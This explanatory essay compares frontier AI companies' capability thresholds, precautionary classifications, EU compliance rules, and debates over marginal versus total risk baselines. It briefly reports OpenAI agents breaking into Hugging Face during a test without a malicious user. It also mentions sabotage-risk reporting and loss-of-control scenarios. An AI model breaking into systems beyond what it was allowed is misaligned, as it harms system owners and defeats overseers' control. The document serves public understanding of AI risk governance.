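1. Specialists write a threat model. One concern is a person with basic scientific training who wants to make a known biological weapon. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, has to approve the threat model.
2. The company turns the threat model into a threshold by describing the ability that would make such an attack significantly more likely. Here it is "meaningful" help to a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021.
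3. Testers evaluate the model during development and before deployment, and try to bring out everything it can do.
4. The company classifies the model as High, Critical or below both, using the test results and expert judgement.
5. A High model needs protection against theft during development and safeguards against misuse before release. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI has no plan to release it.
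6. The Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice. A committee of the board oversees the decision.

The fourth step involves the most judgement because the threshold is defined in words such as "meaningful", while the tests produce scores, and no formula connects them. Some companies have tried to address this by using numbers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies, found that xAI and the coding company Magic relied heavily on benchmark scores. Outsiders can check a score easily, at least until models become too capable for the benchmark to measure.

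In October 2024, Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance because fixed tests might miss new risks or raise false alarms, according to the change log in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It kept the description of the dangerous ability and chose the tests again as models changed. So the description is usually the fixed part of these policies, and the company decides each time what evidence would satisfy it.

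### The thresholds compared

The main thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks are below. A zero-day exploit attacks software through a flaw its maker does not yet know about. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is Anthropic's name for a set of protections that includes filters on dangerous requests and answers, access controls, payments to outsiders who find jailbreaks, and defences against theft.

| Threshold | Wording | What the company undertakes |
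|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biological and chemical | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices "to create known biological or chemical threats" | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before external deployment |
| OpenAI, Critical, biological and chemical | Enables an expert "to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or, connected to equipment, makes a regulated or novel biological threat "without human intervention" | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security |
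| OpenAI, High, cybersecurity | "Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" | Security controls, and safeguards for external deployment and large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, Critical, cybersecurity | Finds and develops "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems unaided, or devises and executes novel attacks from a high-level goal | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security |
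| Anthropic, CB-1, non-novel weapons | Can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections |
| Anthropic, CB-2, novel weapons | Can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to novel weapons with catastrophic potential | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use |
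| Google DeepMind, critical capability level for weapons (version 3.0) | Gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", leading to additional expected harm at severe scale | Apply mitigations; the framework also has conditions for halting deployment and development |

OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1 describe much the same danger, that a novice makes a known weapon with a model's help. Google DeepMind's level covers similar people but also mentions expected harm, so it is partly a risk threshold. All three companies measure a model's help against an earlier state of technology. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021, Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI, and Anthropic's CB-2 uses a world where the best models are those of 2023. A model that meets a threshold therefore still meets it after a competitor releases something just as capable.

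The companies differ most over cyberattacks. OpenAI would have to halt development if a model gained a certain cyberattack ability, but Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for that ability. Anthropic had assessed cyber operations without setting a formal threshold, and it removed them from its policy altogether in February 2026.

Both companies also have thresholds for AI research, because a model that speeds up the development of its successors could make every other danger arrive sooner. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it has the same effect as giving each of the company's researchers a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, it cuts the time between model generations to a fifth of what it was in 2024. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace its whole research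 staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation.

### How providers decide under the EU Code

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks (roughly, those that could affect society as a whole). A provider can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, and it must then give its safety framework to the EU's AI Office (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

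Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, a signatory must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk it has identified. It must base the tiers on what a model can do, though it may also use the model's tendencies or estimates of risk. There must be at least one tier that the model has not reached. The signatory must then explain how it uses the tiers, with a safety margin, to judge whether a risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.2, it may go ahead with the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must act, for example by adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and then assess the risks again.

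The Code doesn't set a numerical limit for acceptable risk. The provider sets the tiers, measures the model against them and judges whether the risk is acceptable, and the AI Office can ask it to justify each step. Having to justify its decisions makes it harder for a provider to ignore an inconvenient result, but does much less to stop it from setting its tiers too high.

A company may also apply different definitions of catastrophic risk to the same model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets European and Californian requirements. OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework alongside it, noting that the two may define catastrophic risk differently.

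### Treating doubt as if the capability were present

Tests often fail to settle whether a model has reached a threshold, so a company needs a rule for doubtful cases. OpenAI and Anthropic have generally treated such a model as though it had the capability. Under this "cannot rule out" rule, a developer must show that a model is below the threshold before releasing it without the extra safeguards.

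An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, allowed the company to deploy a model on either of two grounds. The first was that the model was "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds for ordinary protections to be enough. The second was that the model had passed a threshold, but Anthropic had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and checked that the model needed nothing stronger. A model that might have reached a threshold did not qualify on the first ground, so it needed the safeguards.

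A test can rule out a capability without being able to prove it. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 20% chance that a model could really help a novice make a weapon. Of the models with this ability, 98% would pass a certain quick test, but so would 70% of the models without it, because the test covers mostly textbook knowledge. Failing the test would lower the probability that the model has the ability to about 1.6%, which is good evidence of safety, while passing would raise it only to about 26%.

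Once models routinely pass such tests, the developer can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results are only weak evidence that it is high. Anthropic says it is in this position in biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests, and calls it a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more capable models had come out by the time the trial ended.

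The rule is easy to defend here. By the comparison of losses described earlier, a 26% chance justifies restriction if wrongly clearing the model would be at least about three times as bad as wrongly restricting it. For a weapon that could kill thousands, the ratio would be far higher. The rule is harder to defend when it requires stopping work altogether.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, the first time it had used them. The company said it had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds make weapons. It had found that the model's knowledge of such weapons exceeded that of earlier models, and it could no longer clearly rule out the danger. It did rule out the need for the next level of protection.

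In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, as High capability in biology and chemistry. It did so as a precaution, stating that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

In February 2026, the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, this too was a precaution, because OpenAI had established only that the model might meet the threshold.

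**GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026.** OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reported that tests of Astra over the previous few days had shown significant advances in coding and cybersecurity. After consulting experts, the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level, one level above earlier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been at High. However, the tests had not shown that Astra could find serious flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

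OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing. Its framework requires a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI may have regarded the stricter requirements as that standard, but it did not say so in the post, and outsiders could not tell whether it had followed its own rule exactly. In August OpenAI had only reported a doubt, but on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it classified Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level. It began a restricted release two days later.

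Anthropic classed Claude Opus 5.5, which it launched on 22 September 2026, as reaching the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. It therefore made a definite judgment about the upper threshold instead of treating the model as another uncertain case. How reassuring this is depends on the definition of CB-2, which Anthropic had changed in May. In February, under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" groups such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources to make weapons far more destructive than Covid-19. Since May, a model has met it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds, and the weapon need only be about as destructive as Covid-19.

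The change made the threshold easier to reach in one respect, because a model now meets it if it could replace a specialist in designing a weapon about as bad as Covid-19. It also made the threshold harder to reach in another, because greatly speeding up an expert team's work on something far worse is no longer enough unless the model could replace the team's scarcest specialist. A model below CB-2 is now one that can't replace such a specialist, though it may still considerably help a team that already has one.

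### Limits on risk itself

A capability threshold doesn't specify how much risk the developer will accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that established safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm. A description of what a model can do includes neither, so two companies could adopt the same threshold even if one would accept ten times the chance of disaster that the other would.

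Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a remedy in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A company would first set a limit on the risk itself, for instance that a model may add no more than a given number of percentage points to the likelihood of cybercriminals doing a given amount of damage. It would then derive its capability thresholds from this limit and rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding about a particular model. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. In the long run they would prefer regulators to set the limits, since the public bears the risk.

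The formula for attacks from the previous section, N × a × u, shows how the second step might work. Suppose the company will accept an added probability of 0.1% a year. It expects 20 people to try (N), and half of them to get help from a model without safeguards (a). The highest acceptable value of u, the amount by which that help raises each one's chance of success, is then

0.001 / (20 × 0.5) = 0.0001,

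or one in 10,000. Specialists would have to describe the ability that gives this much help, and that description would become the capability threshold. With safeguards that cut the share who get help to one in a hundred, the company could accept a model with u as high as one in 200. It would have a reason for both its threshold and the strength of its safeguards.

Both limits depend on the guess that 20 people will try. If the true number is 80, the limits are four times too high. A critic could fairly object that the calculation only moves the guesswork to an earlier stage. Moving it earlier still helps, because a company that estimates N afresh for each release will do so when a finished model is waiting and competitors are close behind, and it can lower the estimate slightly whenever a model exceeds the limit. If the company sets and publishes the figure beforehand, any later change will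 be visible.

Companies have mostly taken the third step of the proposal without the first. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks, and every one got less than 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. One practical reason is that companies can run a capability test in days, whereas an estimate of risk depends on attackers they know little about. A published figure would also be awkward to defend, because a company that accepted a 0.1% chance of mass death would have to explain who had agreed to it. This difficulty is a good reason to have a public body choose the figure, but a poor reason to leave it unstated, since any company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk.

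### Thresholds set by the companies they bind

The arrangement's most obvious weakness is that the company writes the threshold, tests the model, judges the result and can revise the threshold afterwards. Stelling and colleagues used 65 criteria to compare the twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The researchers acknowledge that low scores are natural in such a young field, but a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the field's youth explains only part of the shortfall. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that many avoided committing to pause development by using phrases such as "may consider".

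Anthropic's policy is the best-documented case. Until February 2026 the company described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that language. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors, such as maintaining its ASL-3 protections, from what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. Strong defences against well-resourced attackers are now among the industry-wide recommendations.

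Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment in two cases. If it has, or is about to have, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI research, and it clearly leads its competitors, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control. It will also wait if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Neither promise covers the case most people worry about, a close race against less careful companies.

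Anthropic argues that a pause by one developer might make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The argument is coherent, but every competitor can make it too, and if they all do, none of them will pause. Anthropic itself concludes that third parties should eventually decide which developers have to argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough.

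In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the research group GovAI give the main objections to the change and the replies to them. They began with a rather negative view of it. The objections are that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. A pause would also have been a credible warning because it would have been costly. An official report that concludes the risk is too high but defends going ahead would attract much less attention.

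Williams and Freund became more positive on closer study, partly because the old promise had been weaker than it looked. A footnote already allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. The promise also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very costly measures or a pause. Williams and Freund think it is better to be open about such constraints than to leave in place a promise that the company would break under pressure. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was always free to revise the policy, although he concedes that readers could easily have thought the company had bound itself.

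These replies are a fair defence of Anthropic's candour, but they confirm the critics' main point that the thresholds did not constrain the company. Anthropic's handling of one AI research threshold is especially hard to reconcile with the "cannot rule out" rule. A model would cross that threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but added that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. As an extra precaution, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one.

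There may have been good reasons for the change. Anthropic has since revised the remaining threshold twice and describes it as difficult to put into practice. A threshold drafted before anyone understood the ability in question may have been in the wrong place, and a company that could never correct it would be stuck with the mistake. OpenAI has also changed what it tracks. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from its framework and now handles it through other policies, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. But when a company changes a threshold just as its models approach it, outsiders can't tell whether the company is correcting a mistake or making things easier for itself. They could judge this better if companies had to publish how their current models would be classed under the old wording, and if someone outside the company had to approve any change that removed a safeguard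 requirement.

Version 3.0 does require Anthropic to publish more, including a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the danger remaining after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. This brings the company closer to the balancing test and gives critics more to examine. But Anthropic will be "grading its own homework", as Williams and Freund put it, for most reports, because outside review is compulsory only when a report covers models that could dramatically accelerate research and Anthropic has also removed important information from the public version.

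### How much a precautionary label reveals

A second criticism is that a label given out of caution is poor evidence of danger. In the invented example, the company would apply safeguards to every model that passed the quick test, although only about one in four could help a novice make a weapon. Someone who read that all these models were "High" would overestimate the danger. A journalist or legislator could easily make this mistake with ChatGPT agent or GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI uses the same word for a model that has been shown to meet a threshold and for one that might meet it.

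Developers can reply that the "High" label is an instruction to their own staff to apply safeguards. A fire alarm that is usually set off by burnt toast is still worth obeying if leaving the building is easy and staying in a real fire is deadly. On this view, the safeguards are justified if their burden is small compared with the harm they might prevent, even though most "High" models may be less dangerous than the name suggests. Anthropic reports that it introduced its ASL-3 protections at reasonable cost.

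The reply justifies the safeguards but not wider claims based on the label. Anthropic had hoped that other companies and governments would be persuaded to act when a model crossed a threshold. It now accepts that it had "a weak external case" because it was unsure whether its models had crossed one. A government that wants to order a model off the market would need evidence about that model, and a developer's decision to be careful provides very little. Companies would also have a reason to stop using precautionary labels if officials treated them as admissions of danger.

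The label also becomes less informative with time. A model that barely reaches High and one that falls just short of Critical get the same classification, even though the second may be far more capable. And because OpenAI compares each model with the tools available in 2021, a model can stay at High even if it gives an attacker nothing beyond what a dozen rival products already offer.

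## The case for counting only the risk a model adds

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a stated baseline, such as web search or the models already on sale. The case for counting only this risk rests on the intuition that restricting a model protects no one if a dozen rival products already give attackers the same help. An attacker who can't use one model will use another, and the restriction makes the model's ordinary users worse off.

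Counting only marginal risk also avoids some of the guesswork in estimating how likely a disaster is. In the earlier formula for attacks, N × a × u, nobody knows N, the number of people who will try. But if a model improves an attacker's chances no more than their next-best option would, u is zero and so is the added risk, however many people try. Researchers can compare the model with that option without knowing anything about terrorists. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the research group GovAI, criticise one use of marginal risk but agree that it is generally easier to measure than total risk.

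Restrictions also prevent beneficial uses, most clearly those of open-weight models. Some scientists need a model without safety filters, for example to simulate how people behave, including their toxic speech. Others need to repeat an experiment on the same model, which they can't do if its developer has retired it. Hospitals may want to run a model on their own computers to avoid sending patients' records to another company. Security teams use models to improve fuzzing, which means feeding a program unexpected inputs to expose its flaws. A restriction is certain to lose some of these benefits, so its supporters should be able to point to a harm it would prevent.

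### Six steps from a threat to an estimate

The best-known method for estimating marginal risk comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They designed it for open-weight models and adapted it from threat modelling in computer security. One of the threats they applied it to was automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to search other software for security flaws:

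1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. In this case individual hackers, small groups or states would use an open model to find flaws they could exploit.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models. Attackers had long used fuzzing tools and Metasploit, a free kit for testing how easily someone can break into a system. They also had a built-in advantage, since an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to deal with all of them.
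3. Describe the existing defences. Organisations layer their protections so that a single flaw does not expose everything, scan their own software, and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search with an open model. Sellers on the dark web advertised such tools, but it was unclear whether these relied on open models.
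5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to any new risk. They could use the same models to find and fix flaws, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. State the assumptions. The main ones were that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improved models would not dramatically shift the balance towards attackers.

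They concluded that the marginal risk was low. The same steps gave the opposite result for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open models could be adapted to produce images of a particular person, they ran on an ordinary laptop or phone, and they had already caused documented harm. So the method does not automatically favour release.

The low rating for vulnerability detection dates from February 2024, and the assumption about attackers and defenders is now much harder to rely on. In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. A rating based on the models of early 2024 is now a poor guide to both open and closed models, although Astra is closed and its classification does not show that open models had become equally dangerous.

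Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. One had shown that open models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but the same information was on the internet. An incomplete study leaves open whether a model adds any danger, so the decision again depends on who has the burden of proof. A developer following the "cannot rule out" rule would add safeguards, while one that counted only demonstrated marginal risk would release the model without them.

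The method has other gaps, which its authors acknowledge. It doesn't weigh a release's benefits against its added risk, and it can't detect a kind of harm nobody has thought of. They also left out scenarios in which AI systems themselves take control.

### Defences outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote that paper, made a broader argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually as people found uses for them and adapted to them. On this view, a model's danger depends on how people use it and on what defences an attacker meets after using it.

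Phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, is one example. A request for a persuasive email usually doesn't show whether it came from a charity or a fraudster. If a model refuses every such request, the charity gets no help, and the fraudster can still write the email himself. A spam filter can stop the message whether a person or a model wrote it. Vulnerability detection raises the same difficulty, because a request to find flaws in a program may come from its owner or from a thief.

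Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour an approach to catastrophic risks based mainly on resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from an attack. In slides about the essay, Narayanan says that evaluating a model does not show whether products built on it are useful. A high score on a dangerous-capability test likewise does not mean that an attack using the model would succeed.

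Their argument is convincing for phishing, where defenders can update a filter quickly and a few successful frauds are not a catastrophe. It is less convincing for a new pathogen, since a vaccine takes months to develop and one successful attack could be catastrophic. Even where resilience is the right long-term answer, hospitals and software makers need time to build it, and a temporary restriction on a model might give them that time. The argument also assumes that a person misuses the model, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test without a malicious user.

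### Marginal risk in company policies

Meta went furthest in basing its policy on marginal risk. Its *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* set thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could lead to catastrophe. Under the definition that Williams and colleagues quote, a model reached the critical threshold only if the scenario would not occur without that particular model.

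In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, the Center for AI Policy objected that it was unclear how to apply "uniquely" if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same thing. Read literally, the word would keep two equally dangerous models below the threshold because neither would be unique, even though together they had made an attack possible.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* replaces "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute". Two models can both contribute substantially to the same attack, so Meta can no longer automatically excuse its own model because a rival's offers similar help. Meta still has to decide what counts as a substantial contribution and what baseline to measure it against.

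Other companies use the idea in a more limited way. Amazon bases its thresholds on help beyond what publicly available research or tools such as internet search provide. Microsoft also compares its models with already available open-weight models. Google DeepMind may lower the security it recommends for a model if that model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker protection. The FRONTIER Act's exclusion for publicly available information uses a stricter baseline because it counts only sources other than AI models.

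OpenAI added a section on marginal risk to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the reduction and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

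These conditions are sensible but hard to meet. A company would need to know what a rival's model can do, though it often struggles to find out what its own model can do. It would also need to know how well the rival's safeguards work, including secret ones, and it has a commercial reason to conclude that they work poorly.

Even an accurate comparison might not justify weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues point out that misuse stays constant only if attackers know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by using two models together. If an attacker knows only the famous product, relaxing its safeguards gives him help he would not otherwise have found. Accidents differ from misuse because each model has its own users, so a second chatbot that gives dangerous health advice will harm additional people.

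### How the baseline decides the answer

Suppose 1,000 novices attempt a harmless stand-in for one step in making a weapon, and 60 succeed with a new model's help. The table compares this with the number who would succeed using other tools. All the figures are invented.

| Baseline | Successes per 1,000 without the new model | Successes the new model adds | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
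| No generative AI (the tools of 2021) | 10 | 50 | 6.0 |
| Web search today | 15 | 45 | 4.0 |
| Last year's best model | 40 | 20 | 1.5 |
| A rival's current model | 58 | 2 | 1.03 |

The model is equally capable in every row. A developer could truthfully report a sixfold increase or an increase of about 3%, and a reader who saw only one of these figures would have very incomplete information.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend stating the increase in risk in absolute terms, because a ratio doesn't show how common the harm already was. They also note that developers have not settled whether the baseline should include their own earlier models. If it does, a company that released a dangerous model last year can use it to justify releasing a slightly more dangerous one now.

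Some researchers have tried to estimate risk against a baseline without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with the steps of a possible attack and estimates each as if nobody used a language model, based on historical frequencies, past cases and expert judgement. Analysts then estimate the same steps with language models included, and the difference is the marginal risk. This does not work in the same way for loss of control over an AI system, because that risk does not exist without AI.

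*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the approach to attacks such as ransomware against small companies. In that scenario, criminals break in through a flaw in software exposed to the internet, then demand money both to unlock the company's data and to keep it private. The paper compares a world in which attackers make no significant use of AI with one in which all of them use it fully. This gives an estimate of how much AI as a whole has increased the danger, which comparing two current models can't provide.

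### Small increases that add up

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, for instance by assuming the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen warn that, with a post-AI baseline, every model may look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

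For example, suppose the risk starts at 100 and developers may release any model that raises the current level by no more than 15%. Developers release six models in turn, and each raises the current level by 10%.

| Release | Risk level afterwards | Increase on previous level | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 133 | 10% | 33% |
| 4 | 146 | 10% | 46% |
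| 5 | 161 | 10% | 61% |
| 6 | 177 | 10% | 77% |

All six models pass, yet together they raise the total risk by 77%, since 1.1 to the sixth power is about 1.77. The rule lets each developer add more risk as the total grows. An absolute limit of 15 points per release would have stopped the sixth model, which adds 16, but the first five would still have raised the total by 61%.

Real risk may not grow so steadily. An attacker who already has the best model gains little from another that is slightly worse, and defences may improve between releases. But the example shows that limiting the risk each release adds does not limit the total. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in risk. It especially criticises developers who judge a new open-weight release against their previous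 one, because nobody can take either back. A company can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, which lowers the baseline again.

*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a blunter objection. It describes a hypothetical laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance of causing a pandemic every month. Few people would find that risk more acceptable if they learned that other laboratories were just as careless.

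The discussion under the post includes an example of three developers who each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 99.2%. It would fall to zero if all three stopped, but only to 96% if one did, so each can claim to add just 3.2 percentage points.

The right baseline therefore depends partly on who is deciding. One developer can't control the others, so it has to take their models as given when estimating what its own restraint would achieve. A government that can regulate all three has no reason to take any of their models as given, and should look at the total risk. Even for a single developer, counting only the added risk has limits, because its decision affects what the others do next. Koessler and colleagues worry that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

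### The fixed baseline and its difficulty

The obvious reply to the cumulative objection is to measure every release against a fixed baseline, as OpenAI does with the tools available in 2021. In the example, the first model would stay within the 15% limit, but the second would exceed it by bringing the total to 21% above the baseline. Developers could no longer use one another's releases to justify their own.

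But suppose the limit applies to only one company, its rivals release all six models anyway, and the level reaches 177. The company then finishes a model that adds nothing to what is already available. Its model is far over the limit when measured against the fixed baseline, yet restricting it would protect nobody. This problem led people to count marginal risk in the first place. The fixed baseline correctly shows that the total is too high, but the remedy has to include the models already on the market.

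A fixed baseline also becomes harder to measure against over time. To compare a model with the tools of 2021, researchers need a control group that works without AI. By 2026 search engines often showed AI-written answers above their other results, and many participants had spent years learning from chatbots. Researchers can restrict which tools participants use during a trial but can't remove what participants have already learned from chatbots. Software, laboratory equipment and defences have changed as well, and these changes account for part of any difference from 2021.

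Developers have not agreed on a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found in 2026 that developers compared their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous models or competitors' models. They warn that without a shared baseline, the total risk could rise unnoticed while each favourable comparison creates a false sense of safety. They call this a shortcoming in how companies apply risk management. That seems too mild, because companies that choose different baselines may also disagree about whether they are responsible for a danger that others helped to create.

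Ziosi and colleagues compare counting only added risk with a European transport rule called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art. A new railway signalling system usually replaces an old one, so under this rule each replacement maintains or lowers the risk level. But a new AI model often joins the models already in use, and developers who tolerate small increases can push the risk level up. Williams and colleagues doubt that a regulator would let an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had more passenger deaths.

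The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing open-weight models with existing tools and closed models. It would reserve the most intensive testing, outside audits and monitoring for open models that surpass the most advanced closed models. However, it warns that most evaluations still lack a systematic baseline, and that a comparison made on release day does not show how much harm a model could do later. Users can train an open model further and weaken its protections, so the framework calls for explicit conditions that trigger a new comparison.

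A developer could use both kinds of baseline and report how far AI has raised the danger since a fixed date and how much this model would add today. If the first figure is high and the second is close to zero, restricting one more model will achieve little, and the whole industry needs to reduce the risk. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

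## The case for acting before a capability is dangerous

A developer that wants its safeguards ready when a model becomes dangerous has to start building them while its models are still safe. Filters, monitoring and defences against theft take months to build and test, and models keep improving in the meantime. If the developer waits until a test shows that a model is dangerous, its safeguards will be unfinished when it needs them. If it has already published the model's weights (its parameters), it can't withdraw them. People who favour early action therefore want developers to base their decisions partly on forecasts of what their models will soon be able to do.

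A test just before release may come too late even for the model being tested. Companies use their newest models internally for weeks or months before releasing them publicly, as Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues describe in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced cyberattack abilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it. Someone could steal a model during that period, so the defences against theft have to be ready by the time the model exists.

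### Acting on thin evidence

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the International AI Safety Report, said the gap between the pace of progress and "our ability to implement effective safeguards" remained a critical challenge, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

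It is easy to act too early or too late. Suppose that in July 2024 a legislature had required extra safeguards for any model that came close to human experts on LAB-Bench, the biology test published that month. By September, o1-preview was close on one set of questions. The law would soon have covered most new models, whether or not they helped anyone in a laboratory. Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because more capable models may come out in the meantime, as they did before Anthropic's long laboratory trial ended.

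The dilemma is less severe for measures that are easy to undo. A company can drop an extra round of tests the next month if it proves pointless, but a legislature may take years to repeal a bad law.

### How large a safety margin has to be

A safety margin is a gap between the level at which a developer acts and the level it believes to be dangerous. The gap has to be at least as large as the growth in capability while the developer prepares. If capability doubles every d months and preparation takes m months, capability will grow by a factor of

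2^(m/d).

METR's measurements suggest two values for d. METR tracks a model's time horizon, the length of software task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it. In its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR compared the model with a long-run trend in which the horizon doubled every seven months and a more recent one in which it doubled every four.

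| Months the margin must cover | Growth if capability doubles every 7 months | Growth if capability doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 6 | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 9 | 2.4 times | 4.8 times |
| 12 | 3.3 times | 8 times |

Suppose, for illustration, that models become dangerous at a time horizon of 20 hours. A company that needs six months to prepare would have to start when its models reached about 11 hours if progress follows the slower trend, or about 7 hours if it follows the faster one.

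The margin also has to cover the time between tests. If the company tests every three months, a model could cross the starting level the day after a test, and nobody would notice until the next one. The company would then need a nine-month margin and would have to start at about 8 hours or about 4 hours. But a company that keeps safeguards half-built can use a smaller margin and leave more of its models unrestricted.

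Developers may have little time to build safeguards between one capability threshold and the next. OpenAI's first model to reach its High threshold in cybersecurity came only about seven months before its first to reach Critical. If work on a safeguard that took a year to build had begun when the first model reached High, the safeguard would have been ready about five months after the first Critical model.

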